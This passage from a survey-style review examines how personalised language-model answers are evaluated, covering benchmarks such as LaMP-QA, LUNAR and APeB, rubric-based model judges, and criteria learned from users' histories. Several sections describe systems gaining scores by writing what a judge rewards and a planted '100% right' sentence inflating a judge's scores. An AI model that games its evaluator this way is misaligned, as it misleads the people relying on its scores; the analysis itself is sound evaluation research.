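Salemi and Zamani chose forum posts because they build up over years and come from people with real problems. But the posts cover only what someone was willing to ask strangers in public. The runner, for example, may have asked a forum about her tomatoes but a chatbot about her knee. Forum users also tend to explain their circumstances at length because their readers don't know them, so a system that does well with forum posts may get less information from short chatbot prompts.

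Shopping records show what people did as well as what they asked for. In *APeB*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 5,648 shopping sessions from a video platform with a built-in shop. For each session, a model receives the user's search, up to 60 days of their earlier activity, and about 14 products they viewed. It must then identify the one they bought.

Yang and colleagues ran the three-way control on 500 sessions. In each comparison, the model chose between the purchased product and one of the others. GPT-5.2 chose the purchase 70.8 per cent of the time with no history, 68.1 per cent with another shopper's history and 83.1 per cent with the buyer's own. The benefit of the right history accounts for 12.3 points of the 15-point gap between the two histories, and harm from the wrong history for only 2.7. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar pattern. The other shopper's history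 matched the buyer's in length but not necessarily in the kind of product, so the doubt about topic applies here too.

The benefit was much smaller when the model had to find the purchase among all the products. Given the user's early, vague search, GPT-5.2 ranked the purchase first 23.8 per cent of the time without history and 25.6 per cent with 60 past records. With the user's later, more specific search, the figures were 33.4 and 37.4 per cent. Longer histories didn't help, and two other models did slightly worse with 240 records than with 60.

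A purchase is still a single choice, and several of the other products may also have suited the buyer. In a check on 100 sessions, human judges ranked the purchased product first only 34 per cent of the time for vague searches and 40 per cent for specific ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that purchases also depend on what the platform displays and has in stock.

Their sample consists of unusually keen users, because everyone in it had looked at products or videos at least five times a day for the previous 30 days. Each person also searched at least twice, viewed at least ten items and bought something within half an hour of the first search. These rules give the researchers plenty of history, but leave out people who shop occasionally or think about a purchase for a week.

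### Histories written by a language model

Logs from everyday apps would cover more of a person's life. In *LUNAR*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) wanted to test whether models could combine evidence about clothing, food, housing and travel. They describe real logs of this kind as sparse, incomplete and hard to access because of privacy rules, so they had a language model write artificial ones. It generated 143,008 records covering twelve weeks for 150 users.

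The model started with real demographic records and expanded them into profiles of interests and habits. It planned each user's weeks, then days, then times of day, and finally filled in individual records. At each step, it used anonymised logs from a commercial service platform as a guide, and the researchers removed those real records from the finished dataset.

They compared the synthetic logs with real ones using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Giving the model real logs as a guide reduced the divergence for behaviour amounts from 0.330 to 0.105. That is still almost three times the divergence between real logs, which was 0.037. The comparison also covers the whole group, so it does not show whether one user's meals, journeys and purchases fit together as a real person's would.

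LUNAR is also limited by how the researchers matched histories to questions. A model first answered each question without any history. Models then worked out what personal information could improve that answer, and the researchers retrieved or synthesised records that supplied it. LUNAR is therefore a reasonable test of whether a system can find and use relevant records, but it cannot show how often a real person's history would contain any.

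Even finding the relevant records in a user's history is difficult for a model. All 19 models in the test scored higher when given only those records than when given all twelve weeks. The best average was 4.07 out of 5 with the relevant records and 3.90 with the full logs. A language model gave these scores too, because there was no user to ask.

### People's judgments at three stages

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested how well the usual methods work with real conversations and human judges. They collected 550 conversations from 50 users in WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. They split personalisation into three stages: extracting facts about the user, choosing which facts matter for a new prompt, and writing a response that uses them. Paid annotators made 5,949 judgments at the first stage, 11,919 at the second and 1,101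 at the third.

For the first stage, a language model extracted lasting facts, such as "user is a Java developer", from each user's conversations. Three annotators then checked 1,983 facts about 47 WildChat users and 30 users from three synthetic datasets. They marked an additional 22 per cent of the facts from real conversations as uncertain or wrong. A language model sorted the uncertain cases by reason. In 53.9 per cent, the extracting model had generalised too far, such as by inferring that someone was learning French from a single translation request. In another 16.1 per cent, it had mistaken the content of a task for information about the user, such as when it recorded the marketing experience in a fictional cover letter as the user's own.

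The researchers could repair many of these errors by training a small model to flag doubtful facts and sending those facts back for revision. In a trial with 250 facts, the share that people accepted rose from 58 to over 90 per cent.

At the second stage, annotators and five language models decided which of 3,969 facts should affect the response to a particular prompt. Each annotator marked about 20 per cent as relevant, and the models marked 40 to 60 per cent. The models agreed with each other more than the annotators did, so agreement among models was poor evidence that they were right. Similarity in meaning, which LaMP-QA's search program relies on, predicted the annotators' choices even less well than the models did.

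In the third stage, the researchers gave the five models only facts that most annotators had judged relevant. Each model wrote one response with those facts and one without, and annotators compared the two on a five-point scale. They rated 54.6 per cent of the personalised responses no better than the generic ones. The two best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged only slightly above the neutral midpoint. Personalisation made the responses from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 worse.

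All five models gave the personalised responses higher ratings than people did. Some open-weight models (which anyone can download) gave a response a higher rating for mentioning a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", whereas people were almost indifferent to such phrases. The correlation with human ratings was about 0.37 for the best model judge and about 0.3 for reward models that the researchers trained on those ratings.

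The 54.6 per cent includes ties, so annotators preferred the personalised response in the other 45.4 per cent of cases. More importantly, three strangers rather than the WildChat users judged the responses, and the prompts came from another dataset, not from those users. The strangers' ratings agreed only modestly, with a correlation of 0.325. The study therefore shows that personalised responses often fail to impress an outside reader who knows the relevant facts. The runner might value a warning about her knee that a stranger considers unnecessary, or dislike a reminder that a stranger considers thoughtful. Zhang, Liu and August themselves say that the user should ideally be the judge.

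### What this implies for invented histories

Only the first stage compares real histories with invented ones, and its results suggest that invented histories make personalisation look easier than it is. When a language model writes conversations to express a list of traits, those traits will usually be easy to recover. Traits are often harder to infer from real conversations, because people ask for help translating languages they aren't learning and write cover letters for fictional characters.

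Real histories aren't necessarily more varied than synthetic ones, though. When the researchers measured how much the extracted facts differed between users, ordinary WildChat users fell within the range of the three synthetic datasets. A subset of 5,000 users was more varied than any of the synthetic datasets, but the researchers had selected it for variety.

An invented user can't judge a response, so evaluators who use invented histories often rely on a model judge instead. In the other two stages, these models treated facts as relevant too often and overrated the responses that used them. A system could therefore score highly for finding and mentioning a planted fact, even if a real user would have preferred the generic response. Balepur and colleagues argue for a similar reason that real progress in personalisation requires real users.

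Invented histories are still useful when the test has a definite right answer, as with PersonaMem's user who develops a gluten allergy. An evaluator can also change one fact, such as the allergy, and keep the rest of the history the same, which is almost impossible with real people.

### Privacy, consent and finding the same person again

A long history can reveal someone's health, movements and spending. Users may have agreed to publish a forum post or store a conversation without expecting a researcher to combine years of such records into a profile. Zhang, Liu and August acknowledge concerns about consent even though the conversations they used were already public. Yang and colleagues say they followed the platform's privacy policies and data contracts, but that does not mean each shopper was asked to take part in a study.

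To make shoppers harder to identify, each record has its identifiers removed, its times and prices blurred, and its brand names replaced with similar ones throughout. These changes also prevent a later researcher from asking the buyer whether another product would have done just as well. WildChat has a related problem because its users appear only as scrambled internet addresses, so a single "user" may be a household, and nobody can ask its members to rate a response.

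A system can also expose private details in its answers. In LUNAR, a model judge lowered a response's privacy score if it gave exact times and places, displayed unrelated records or guessed at the user's personality. Gemini Flash had the highest personalisation score with full logs but a poor privacy score, while Kimi-K2.6 did well on both. An evaluator who rewards every use of history would miss this difference.

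Even with consent, histories go out of date. If the runner's knee has healed, a system that reads last winter's posts would be too cautious. The general preferences in Kirk and colleagues' study mostly held up for two years, and such preferences probably last longer than injuries. An evaluator can ask users which parts of their history still apply, but only if the users can be found. About two thirds of that study's original participants did not take part again.

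One way to avoid collecting users' histories is to have them run the test in their own accounts. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste in prompts and copy the replies into a survey. The chatbots could draw on whatever they had stored about each person, and the researchers never needed to see it.

Replies varied much more in users' own accounts than when the researchers queried the same models without an account. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93 per cent of the time without an account and 35 per cent of the time in users' accounts. Simulating users by adding someone else's past conversations to the prompt produced too little variety, and adding an invented profile tended to produce too much. Some of the difference may come from the chat apps themselves, which the study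 could not rule out because it did not have the same people ask again with personalisation switched off. The study also did not measure whether the replies suited the people who received them.

Wang and colleagues limited the study to 13 prompts because participants in pilot tests dropped out of longer surveys. They could have asked each participant to rate the replies, which would have combined each person's history with their own ratings. But the histories would have stayed in the participants' accounts, so anyone testing a new system on them would have had to find the same 800 people again and persuade them to share their data.

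## Scoring against the need the user described

Forum users often write down what they want from an answer, so evaluators don't have to find the same people again to judge a response. A Stack Exchange post has a title, usually a question, and a longer description, called the question narrative, that may explain why the person is asking and what a reply should cover. In LaMP-QA, Salemi and Zamani hide the narrative from the system and use it to score the system's answer, so nobody has to pick a response.

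### From a forum post to a score

Salemi and Zamani started with SE-PQA, a collection of Stack Exchange posts for research on personalised search. A language model removed purely factual questions, which have the same answer whoever asks, then dropped posts whose narratives said too little about what the asker needed. From each remaining narrative, it extracted a list of criteria that an answer should meet. For each criterion, it gave supporting evidence from the narrative and explained why the criterion mattered to the asker.

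The test set contains 2,830 questions about arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. On average, a narrative is 13 to 15 times as long as its question and yields about five criteria. After the system has written an answer, a model judge reads the question, the narrative and the answer, and scores one criterion at a time. The judge gives 0 if the answer does not cover the point, 1 if it covers it somewhat, and 2 if it covers it very well. The evaluator halves each score and takes the average:

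score = (s_1/2 + s_2/2 + … + s_n/2) / n

where s_1 to s_n are the judge's scores on the n criteria.

Suppose the runner had posted her question with a narrative. Her old injury makes her knee swell if she does too much, she wants to run five kilometres by September, she has no gym nearby, and she is not sure when she can safely do more. A system that has not seen the narrative recommends six weeks of strengthening on gym machines before her first run.

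| Criterion | Score | Halved |
|---|---|---|
| Allows for the old knee injury | 2 | 1.0 |
| Says what to do if the knee swells | 1 | 0.5 |
| Works without a gym | 0 | 0.0 |
| Leads to five kilometres by September | 2 | 1.0 |
| Explains when to do more | 1 | 0.5 |

The halved scores add up to 3.0, and dividing by five gives 0.6. The plan would score 1 if it replaced the machines with exercises at home and filled the gaps on swelling and progress. The walk-and-jog plan would also score 1 if it covered the same five points, even though the runner's next six weeks would be quite different. If the right answer were a stored pick, only one of the two plans could match it.

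An evaluator also learns more from scoring responses against the criteria than from the user's pick. The table shows that the gym machines were the main problem. If four candidates all scored badly, the evaluator would know that none met the runner's stated needs.

The equal weights are rather crude, though. A plan whose only fault was omitting advice on swelling would score 0.8, the same as a plan whose only fault was missing the September deadline. The runner would surely mind the missing advice more.

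### The narratives of TREC

Salemi and Zamani trace their approach to the TREC search evaluations. Harman's *Document Detection Data Preparation* describes an early version, which TREC shared with TIPSTER, a programme on search tools for analysts. Older tests had typically given search systems a one-sentence query. For TIPSTER, people who used such systems wrote fuller statements of what they needed, including a narrative that set out what made a document relevant or irrelevant. In one narrative, obituaries of prominent Americans who had died of an identified type of cancer counted as relevant, but notices of only a line or two did not.

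Retired analysts then judged the documents, using the narrative as their definition of the need, and could accept every document that met it. In one set of 50 topics, the median topic had 277 relevant documents, so this kind of test has never relied on a need having a single right answer.

The people who wrote the TIPSTER narratives were writing for the judges and had already looked at some relevant documents, whereas a forum user writes to get help from strangers, usually before seeing any answers. According to TREC's *Differences in Topic Creation*, the organisers of the seventh TREC restricted narratives to what made a document relevant, leaving out motivation and explanation. Forum posts are full of both, and in LaMP-QA a language model has to turn the posts into criteria.

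On the other hand, a forum narrative is written by the person who has the need, which was not always true at TREC. TREC's *Web Ad Hoc Task* describes topics that began as real queries to MSN Search. NIST's assessors kept the query as the title and wrote the rest based on their own interpretation. In the runner's case, a stranger would read "how to start running" and decide what she probably meant.

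The web assessors at least judged documents for topics they had written themselves. Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, report that NIST still hires the same people to write topics and judge documents, although few current TREC tasks use the traditional format with a narrative. They add that judges disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgments, yet comparisons between search systems stay stable. LaMP-QA's averages may therefore rank systems fairly well even if its judge sometimes misreads a narrative.

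### How well the scores match people's judgments

Salemi and Zamani tested criteria extraction and scoring separately. For the extraction, two annotators rated each list of criteria for 100 questions, with the question and its narrative in view. The average rating was 4.9 out of 5, with an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.87 out of 1. The instructions defined a 5 as a list containing all the important needs in the narrative and a 1 as a list missing most of them. This scale measures omissions, so annotators had no direct way to mark down a criterion the model had invented.

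The rating also applies only to criteria that Gemini 1.5 Pro extracted for the test and validation questions. To reduce costs, Salemi and Zamani used a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, for the 24,333 training questions. It found about three criteria per question instead of five, or about 40 per cent fewer. The training narratives are only 14 to 22 per cent shorter than the test narratives, so the smaller model probably missed some needs.

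To test the scoring, annotators read each asker's narrative and compared two responses to each of 100 questions, choosing the one that better met the asker's stated needs or declaring a tie. Two annotators judged each pair, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.726. The criteria-based scores matched the annotators' choice in 73 per cent of cases. When the judge read the same narrative but gave each response a single overall mark, the match fell to 58 per cent.

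With only 100 pairs, each of these figures has a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points. Ties may also explain part of the gap. The overall mark had five possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, while an average over five criteria has eleven. The coarser scale will produce more ties, and a tie cannot match the choice of an annotator who preferred one response.

Salemi and Zamani also had the judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, choose directly between two responses. When they reversed the order of the responses, the judge changed its choice in 78 per cent of cases. Random choices would change only half the time, so this judge must have been choosing largely by position. An evaluator could run every comparison in both orders and keep only the pairs with consistent verdicts, but with this judge only 22 per cent of pairs would remain.

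Small judges did badly even with the criteria. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, agreed with the annotators 48 per cent of the time. It gave responses an average score of 0.94, compared with 0.44 from the 32-billion-parameter judge, so its scores could hardly distinguish good responses from poor ones.

The same average score can mean different things under different judges. *Pathways of Thoughts* (Salemi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 1.5 Pro both to write answers and to judge them. Without any user history, its answers scored 0.253, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B had scored 0.327 without history under the Qwen judge. Most likely, Gemini was a stricter judge, not a worse writer. Evaluators can compare systems under one judge, but they cannot treat a score such as 0.6 as the threshold for a good enough answer.

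None of the annotators had asked the questions. The validation also relies on people picking between two responses, and the paper criticises such picks as ground truth, but the annotators' task was narrower than the usual one. They judged which of two visible responses better met a written standard, not which of all possible responses was best. Their picks are reasonable evidence of how well the judge applies a narrative, but they don't show whether the narrative captures everything the asker would have liked.

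The accepted answers on the same forums offer an easy way to check the criteria against askers' own judgments. If the criteria reflect what askers want, the answer an asker accepted should usually score higher than the other answers to the same post. Acceptance is an imperfect signal, as the habits of Stack Exchange users show, but it comes from the person with the need.

### Covering a point and getting it right

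The judge has to decide whether a response covers a point, and a response can cover a point while giving incorrect advice about it. A response to the runner could discuss swelling at length and tell her to keep running through it. A careful judge might refuse to give that response full marks, but the scale doesn't require this.

*Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* contains an example of this risk. A user asks whether eating bone marrow is forbidden. In the accompanying narrative, the user asks whether eating marrow is the same as eating blood and requests references to the Tanakh, the Hebrew Bible. One system's answer covers all three criteria and scores 1.00. It cites the verse the user wanted but contradicts itself, calling marrow generally permissible while also saying that the biblical ban on blood includes marrow.

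Salemi and Zamani give another example in their later work on language feedback. The asker wants to repaint the trim around a front door, says that it is "not wood" but perhaps a composite, and asks whether one particular line of paint is good enough. The system recommends a clear sealer "to protect the wood" and suggests two other paints without mentioning the one in the question. It still scored higher than the competing response on material compatibility and paint recommendation. (The competing response had guessed that the trim was cedar or redwood, so the standard was not high.)

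The scoring also encourages longer answers, because an answer gains marks for each criterion it covers and loses none for material the asker didn't want. In *Pathways of Thoughts*, Salemi and colleagues had a model write several drafts and then either choose the best one or merge them, and merging consistently scored higher. They attribute this to the combined strengths of the drafts, but a merged answer also has more chances to mention something on the hidden list, so it could score higher even if the runner would prefer one clear plan to a blend of four.

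TREC's narratives could describe what to exclude as well as what to include. Harman quotes one about civil unrest that excludes protests with economic motives. An evaluator could add similar restrictions to LaMP-QA's criteria, such as no gym machines or no more than a page of text, and deduct marks from responses that break them.

### What the narrative leaves out

Salemi and Zamani acknowledge that askers may be unsure what they want, or may leave out needs without realising it. They therefore score only the stated needs, so a response that covers all of these counts as satisfactory even if it misses others. This is fair to the system, because nobody can mark it on unrecorded needs. But useful additions earn no credit. The runner might never think to ask about shoes, and a response that mentioned them could be the most helpful one she received.

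A response can also suit her while failing most of the criteria. A sensible adviser might ask what the injury was before recommending anything. That reply belongs to the acceptable set but would score close to zero, which makes it a false rejection.

Similarly, in the bone marrow example, a competing system that scored 0.33 asked the user which religious tradition they meant. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* criticises this as a question about something the user had already made explicit. The user had done so in the narrative, which the system could not see. The user's earlier posts may have revealed the answer, but if they didn't, the question was reasonable.

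In ordinary use, people who know that a detail matters can type it. LaMP-QA removes those details and tests whether the system can guess them from the asker's history. The runner's old posts might reveal her knee injury but not mention September or the lack of a gym. Even an ideal system would then lose marks, and the evaluator could not tell from the score whether a system had missed a clue or had none to find.

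Even a complete narrative describes only the need behind one question. The runner may always prefer short answers that give reasons, but she is unlikely to mention this in a post about her knee. A brisk plan and a chatty one could both meet the five criteria and get the same score, though she would enjoy reading only one. Evaluators who want to test for lasting preferences like these also need criteria drawn from her past.

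The filters also affect whose needs the test represents. A post is kept only if its narrative has enough detail to mark an answer against, which favours people who write at length and already know what they want. Someone who writes two lines in a second language may need a personalised answer just as much. Salemi and Zamani reviewed 500 questions that had passed the first filter and judged that almost all would benefit from personalisation. Their review included no rejected questions, so it could not show how many personal questions the filter had wrongly removed.

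### Training systems on the criteria

LaMP-QA's training questions also come with criteria, and in 2026 several groups used these criteria to train systems directly. The benchmark's creators intended people to train on these questions, which are separate from the test questions. The concern is that the same judge often helps both to train a system and to evaluate it.

*Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the LaMP-QA score as a reward. The system attempted each training question five times, each time listing what the asker might really want before writing an answer. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored the answers against the criteria, and training made high-scoring attempts more likely. Across six models, test scores from the same judge were on average about 7.5 per cent higher than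 with the best alternative.

The reward also included a penalty for resembling a generic answer. Removing the penalty lowered the scores of all six models, so the penalty helped on this test. But it is based on the assumption that a personalised answer should look different from a generic one. If a standard nine-week plan suits a healthy beginner, the penalty would still lower the reward for recommending it.

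It is also unclear how much of the user's need this system had to infer. Amirizaniani and colleagues define the training input as the question together with its narrative, the source of the criteria, but their published prompt has a place only for the question. If the system was given the narrative, its task would be much easier than LaMP-QA's.

*Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization*, published in September 2026, introduces a method called GRASP that uses the criteria to guide almost every word. It starts with two copies of the same model. The student sees the question and the asker's history, as it will in the test, and writes an answer. The teacher also sees the narrative and the criteria. At each point in the student's answer, both copies assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training then changes the student to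 reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

D = Σ p_T(v) log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the two agree exactly. In one example, after the words "Given your", training raised the student's probability of writing "cat" from about 0.00004 to 0.87, close to the teacher's 0.99.

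Before training, the researchers had the teacher answer every training question and kept only those where the Qwen judge gave its answer full marks. This left 37 per cent for Gemma 2 9B and 81 per cent for Qwen3 4B. The same judge then produced the test scores below.

| Model | History only | Planner | GRASP | GRASP with shuffled criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.405 | 0.461 | 0.526 | 0.405 |
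| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.428 | 0.464 | 0.536 | 0.425 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.450 | 0.526 | 0.566 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.518 | 0.614 | 0.618 | 0.516 |

GRASP had the highest average for every model, though it barely beat the planner with Qwen3 4B. For the last column, the researchers gave the teacher criteria from other questions, and the gains disappeared, so the system was learning from criteria that fitted the question, not just from extra text. But like a random user's history, shuffled criteria differ in topic as well as in person, so the gains could come from learning what anyone would want to know about a topic. Testing whether the system learns what a particular person wants would require criteria from different people who had asked the same question.

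The researchers also ran the method of Amirizaniani and colleagues on the same four models. It did well on Qwen 2.5 7B, scoring 0.484, but on Gemma 2 9B it scored 0.398, slightly below the same model with history and no training, so rewarding a system for its LaMP-QA score does not always raise that score.

If the score rises, the system may have become better at working out what people need, or only better at writing what this judge rewards. An evaluator cannot tell which if the same judge was used in training. This judge disagreed with human annotators on about a quarter of pairs before anyone had trained a system against it, so a system could raise its score in many ways that people would not notice or would dislike. For example, if the judge gives full marks to any confident paragraph about swelling, training will encourage such paragraphs whether or not the advice is safe.

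The training and test criteria come from different extraction models, so a system cannot succeed just by learning one model's wording. But all the posts come from Stack Exchange, so a system can still learn what users there tend to ask for.

Human raters can check the judge's scores. In a study of language feedback, Salemi and Zamani trained a model to read the narrative and suggest improvements to a draft. They kept the suggestions that raised the LaMP-QA score most and trained the system to write the improved answers. Its average score was 0.469, compared with 0.453 for the planner. Annotators who compared the two systems' answers to 100 questions preferred the new system's in 44 per cent of cases and the planner's in 23 per cent, with 33 per cent ties. This suggests that the gain was not just due to peculiarities in the judge's scoring. But the annotators were instructed to compare the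 answers using the criteria and the narrative, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the answers met needs that the asker had left out.

Some researchers now use the criteria to test judges as well. *P-GenRM* (2026) presents a personalised reward model. Testing it required a correct ranking of responses, which LaMP-QA does not supply, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o score responses from six systems against the criteria. They treated the resulting ranking of the systems as ground truth and measured how closely each reward model reproduced it.

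Using three judges makes the result depend less on any one judge's habits. If a system was trained on the criteria, evaluators could similarly score it with judges that were not used in the training. If its lead shrank under the new judges, some of that lead probably came from learning the old judge's preferences. Changing the judge would not make up for an incomplete narrative, though, because every judge would use the same list of criteria.

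## Criteria inferred from the user's past, and how to check them

Most people who ask a chatbot a question never write a narrative. If the runner types only "how to start running", an evaluator scoring answers against criteria has to infer her needs from something else, such as a text she wrote, a profile of her, or her earlier choices between responses. These criteria may be wrong, or true of her but irrelevant to running, so the evaluator also needs a way to check them.

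### A text the user wrote

ExPerT scores a system's output against a text that the user wrote for the same task. Salemi and colleagues tested it on product reviews, Reddit posts and research paper abstracts. A language model splits both texts into points, each with the sentences that support it, and pairs each point with the most similar one in the other text, if there is one. The model then judges whether each pair matches in content and whether it matches in writing style. A pair that matches in both scores 1, and a pair that matches in only one scores 0.5.

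Dividing the total by the number of points in the user's text gives a recall score, which falls when the system leaves things out. Dividing it by the number of points in the system's text gives a precision score, which falls when the system adds things. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose the runner once wrote a walk-and-jog plan with four points, and a system now recommends strengthening first, in five points. Two points match in content but not in style, so each scores 0.5. Recall is 1/4, precision is 1/5, and the final score is 0.22. The strengthening plan would suit her, so this low score is a false rejection. ExPerT penalises different wording less than a count of shared words does, but it still uses one text as the right answer. That makes more sense for a product review, where the system is supposed to write what the user would have written, than for advice.

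To test the scores, annotators chose which of two outputs was closer to the user's text in content and style. ExPerT's scores matched their choices on 74 per cent of 100 samples, compared with 69 per cent for two other scores from model judges and 50 per cent or less for word overlap. This supports ExPerT as a measure of resemblance, but the annotators were not the users, so it doesn't show that users would reject the outputs with low scores.

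ExPerT was also hard to manipulate. Adding a sentence that called the answer "100% right" raised a simpler model judge's scores by an average of 12.9 per cent but lowered ExPerT's, presumably because the user's text contained no such claim.

### A profile of the user

*PREF* (Fu, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works without a text written by the user. A language model first lists what any good answer to the question should do. It then reads the user's profile, ranks the list by importance to this user, and adds any missing criteria. Finally, it scores answers against the revised list. For the runner, the general list might include a clear schedule, rest days and a warning about doing too much. If her profile mentioned her knee, the model might move the warning to the top and add a criterion about swelling.

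Fu and colleagues tested this on 200 questions from PrefEval, a benchmark that pairs each question with one user preference and four possible answers, only one of which is satisfactory. For example, a user who dislikes fish might ask for a Japanese dish to try. Across four language models, PREF gave the satisfactory answer the top score 92 to 98 per cent of the time.

It is hard to tell how much the personal criteria contributed to this. The model that scores the answers receives the profile as well as the criteria, so it could take the dislike of fish into account without the criteria. When the researchers used only the general criteria, the accuracy of Llama 3 70B, one of the two larger models, hardly changed. Smaller models gained more from the personal criteria.

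The lists also consisted mostly of general criteria. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the average question had 9.9 general criteria and 0.8 added ones, and about a quarter of the added ones were prohibitions. If all criteria counted equally, a fish dish that met ten general criteria and failed the one about fish would score 10/11, or 0.91. It would rank below an equally good dish without fish, but an evaluator who saw only its score would think it was an excellent answer for this user.

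### Criteria learned from past texts

*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to write personal criteria. The model reads several of a user's earlier texts and proposes criteria that each cover one feature, such as a habit of opening reviews with a joke. It then checks each criterion against those texts. In the strictest setting, one review that opens without a joke removes that criterion.

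This check uses real evidence about the user, but a handful of texts is too few to rule out coincidence. If 80 per cent of the texts a user would be happy with have some feature, there is a 33 per cent chance that five past texts all have it.

A criterion that fits all of a user's texts may also fit everyone else's. Qiu and colleagues therefore rewarded the model when another text by the user scored higher on the criteria than imitations by personalised systems. The table shows how often texts met every criterion after training with a version of this reward that also depended on how well the user's text met the criteria.

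| Task | User's own text | Best imitation | Output without personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.1% | 90.5% | 27.2% |
| Reddit posts | 84.8% | 77.0% | 21.9% |
| News headlines | 83.2% | 81.4% | 33.1% |

The criteria separate the user's texts very well from generic ones, but hardly at all from the best imitations. When the model learned criteria without comparing the user's texts with imitations, almost every text met them. For Amazon reviews, the user's own text and the generic output both met these criteria 100 per cent of the time.

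If a user's own text counts as acceptable, the criteria falsely reject it in 7 to 17 per cent of cases. Imitations that pass are harder to interpret, because they could be false acceptances or good imitations. The training assumes that every imitation is worse than what the user wrote. If the user would happily have posted an imitation, a criterion that excludes it is a mistake, but the model is still rewarded for writing that criterion. The training therefore again treats the user's text as the single right answer.

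The method would also be of limited use for the runner's question. Her old posts show how she writes, but an answer that sounds like her could still be bad for her knee.

### Criteria learned from past choices

Past choices between responses are closer to what the evaluator wants to know, because the user read those responses. *P-CHECK* (Seo and Lee, 2026) uses records of choices between two responses. For each choice in the training data, a language model reads the question, both responses and a summary of the user's history. It then writes a checklist of criteria that the chosen response passes and the rejected one fails.

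Some of these criteria matter more than others, so Seo and Lee weight them. They generate more responses for three users with very different tastes and treat these as rejected too. A criterion gets a high weight if removing it would let the rejected responses score as well as the chosen one. They then train a small model to write a weighted checklist from a user's summary and a new question, without seeing any responses.

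With this method, the user's pick becomes training data. Suppose the runner's choice of the walk-and-jog plan over the strengthening plan is in the records. "The plan includes running in the first week" passes the chosen response and fails the rejected one, so it is a valid entry for the checklist, even though both plans would suit her. The small model may then learn to write similar criteria when people like her ask about returning to cycling or swimming. A false rejection that used to affect one question can now affect many. (The factors in CoPA come from similar explanations of accepted answers, and *P-GenRM* also infers scoring criteria from past choices.)

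The test also uses users' picks as the ground truth. With P-Check's checklists, a model judge scored the chosen response higher in 65 per cent of pairs from the earlier study by Kirk and colleagues, 62 per cent from Arena and 75 per cent from a third benchmark, BESPOKE. Without a checklist, the same judge did so in 53 to 55 per cent. This is a clear improvement, and it was measured on users who were not in the training data. But a judge could also raise its score by learning to favour features, such as length, that lead people to pick a response even when it suits them no better.

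Working out the right criteria from a user's history is the hardest step. Seo and Lee showed four models a user's history, a question and two checklists, one written to justify the user's choice and one to justify the opposite choice. The models did little better than chance at identifying which checklist matched the user's choice. When the researchers gave them the right checklist, the models predicted the user's choices between other responses to the same question 81–87 per cent of the time, up from 52–57 per cent.

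Mistakes in the profile make this harder, since a trait wrongly inferred from one request can become a criterion. Zhang, Liu and August trained a small model to flag doubtful facts. It caught 93 per cent of them, but about two in five of the facts it flagged were sound.

Even a correct fact about the user may not apply to the question. *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wants technical language when studying medicine for an exam but plain language in a medical emergency. Seo and Lee add that some preferences, such as tone or pacing, are difficult to write down as criteria.

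### Necessary and sufficient criteria

Poor criteria can be worse than none. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a test of model judges in which naively generated criteria reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6 to 42.9 per cent. The test did not involve personalisation, where there is even less to check the criteria against.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Over- nor Under-Constrained*, set out what a correct list of criteria would have to achieve. Let A be the acceptable set, C the list of criteria, and M(C) the set of all responses that meet every criterion in C. The list is correct if M(C) = A, which requires two things:

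- **Individual necessity:** every response in A meets each criterion.
- **Joint sufficiency:** every response that meets all the criteria is in A.

False rejections are the responses in A but not in M(C), and there are none exactly when every criterion is necessary. False acceptances are the responses in M(C) but not in A, and there are none exactly when the list is sufficient.

Suppose the runner has no gym nearby, and the evaluator's list says that a plan must allow for her old injury and include running in the first week. The second criterion is unnecessary, because the strengthening plan would suit her without meeting it. An evaluator who insists on every criterion would falsely reject that plan. Removing the second criterion lets the strengthening plan pass, but also allows a plan she can't follow, one that protects her knee with exercises on gym machines. To prevent this false acceptance,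 the list needs a criterion that the plan must work without a gym.

Evaluators who write criteria for general tasks make the same mistakes. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists missing criteria and excessive strictness as defects. In one of its examples, a programming task, a good list of criteria leaves the choice of software library open.

In practice, evaluators often accept a response that meets only some of the criteria. Li and colleagues accept it if the share it meets, s, is at least 0.5. If a list has n criteria, adding another changes the share to

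(ns + 1) / (n + 1) if the response meets the new criterion, or ns / (n + 1) if it does not.

An unnecessary criterion lowers the score of any acceptable response that fails it, and a missing criterion lets some unacceptable responses score too high. Suppose the evaluator has the two correct criteria, about the knee and the gym, and adds three from the plan the runner once picked: running in the first week, three sessions a week, and soft ground. A home strengthening plan that meets only the two correct criteria scores 2/5, so the evaluator rejects it.

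Accepting half marks also weakens the guarantee. With only the two correct criteria, the plan that needs a gym scores 1/2 and passes. The list is formally necessary and sufficient, but the evaluator still accepts a plan the runner cannot use.

### Auditing criteria with counterexamples

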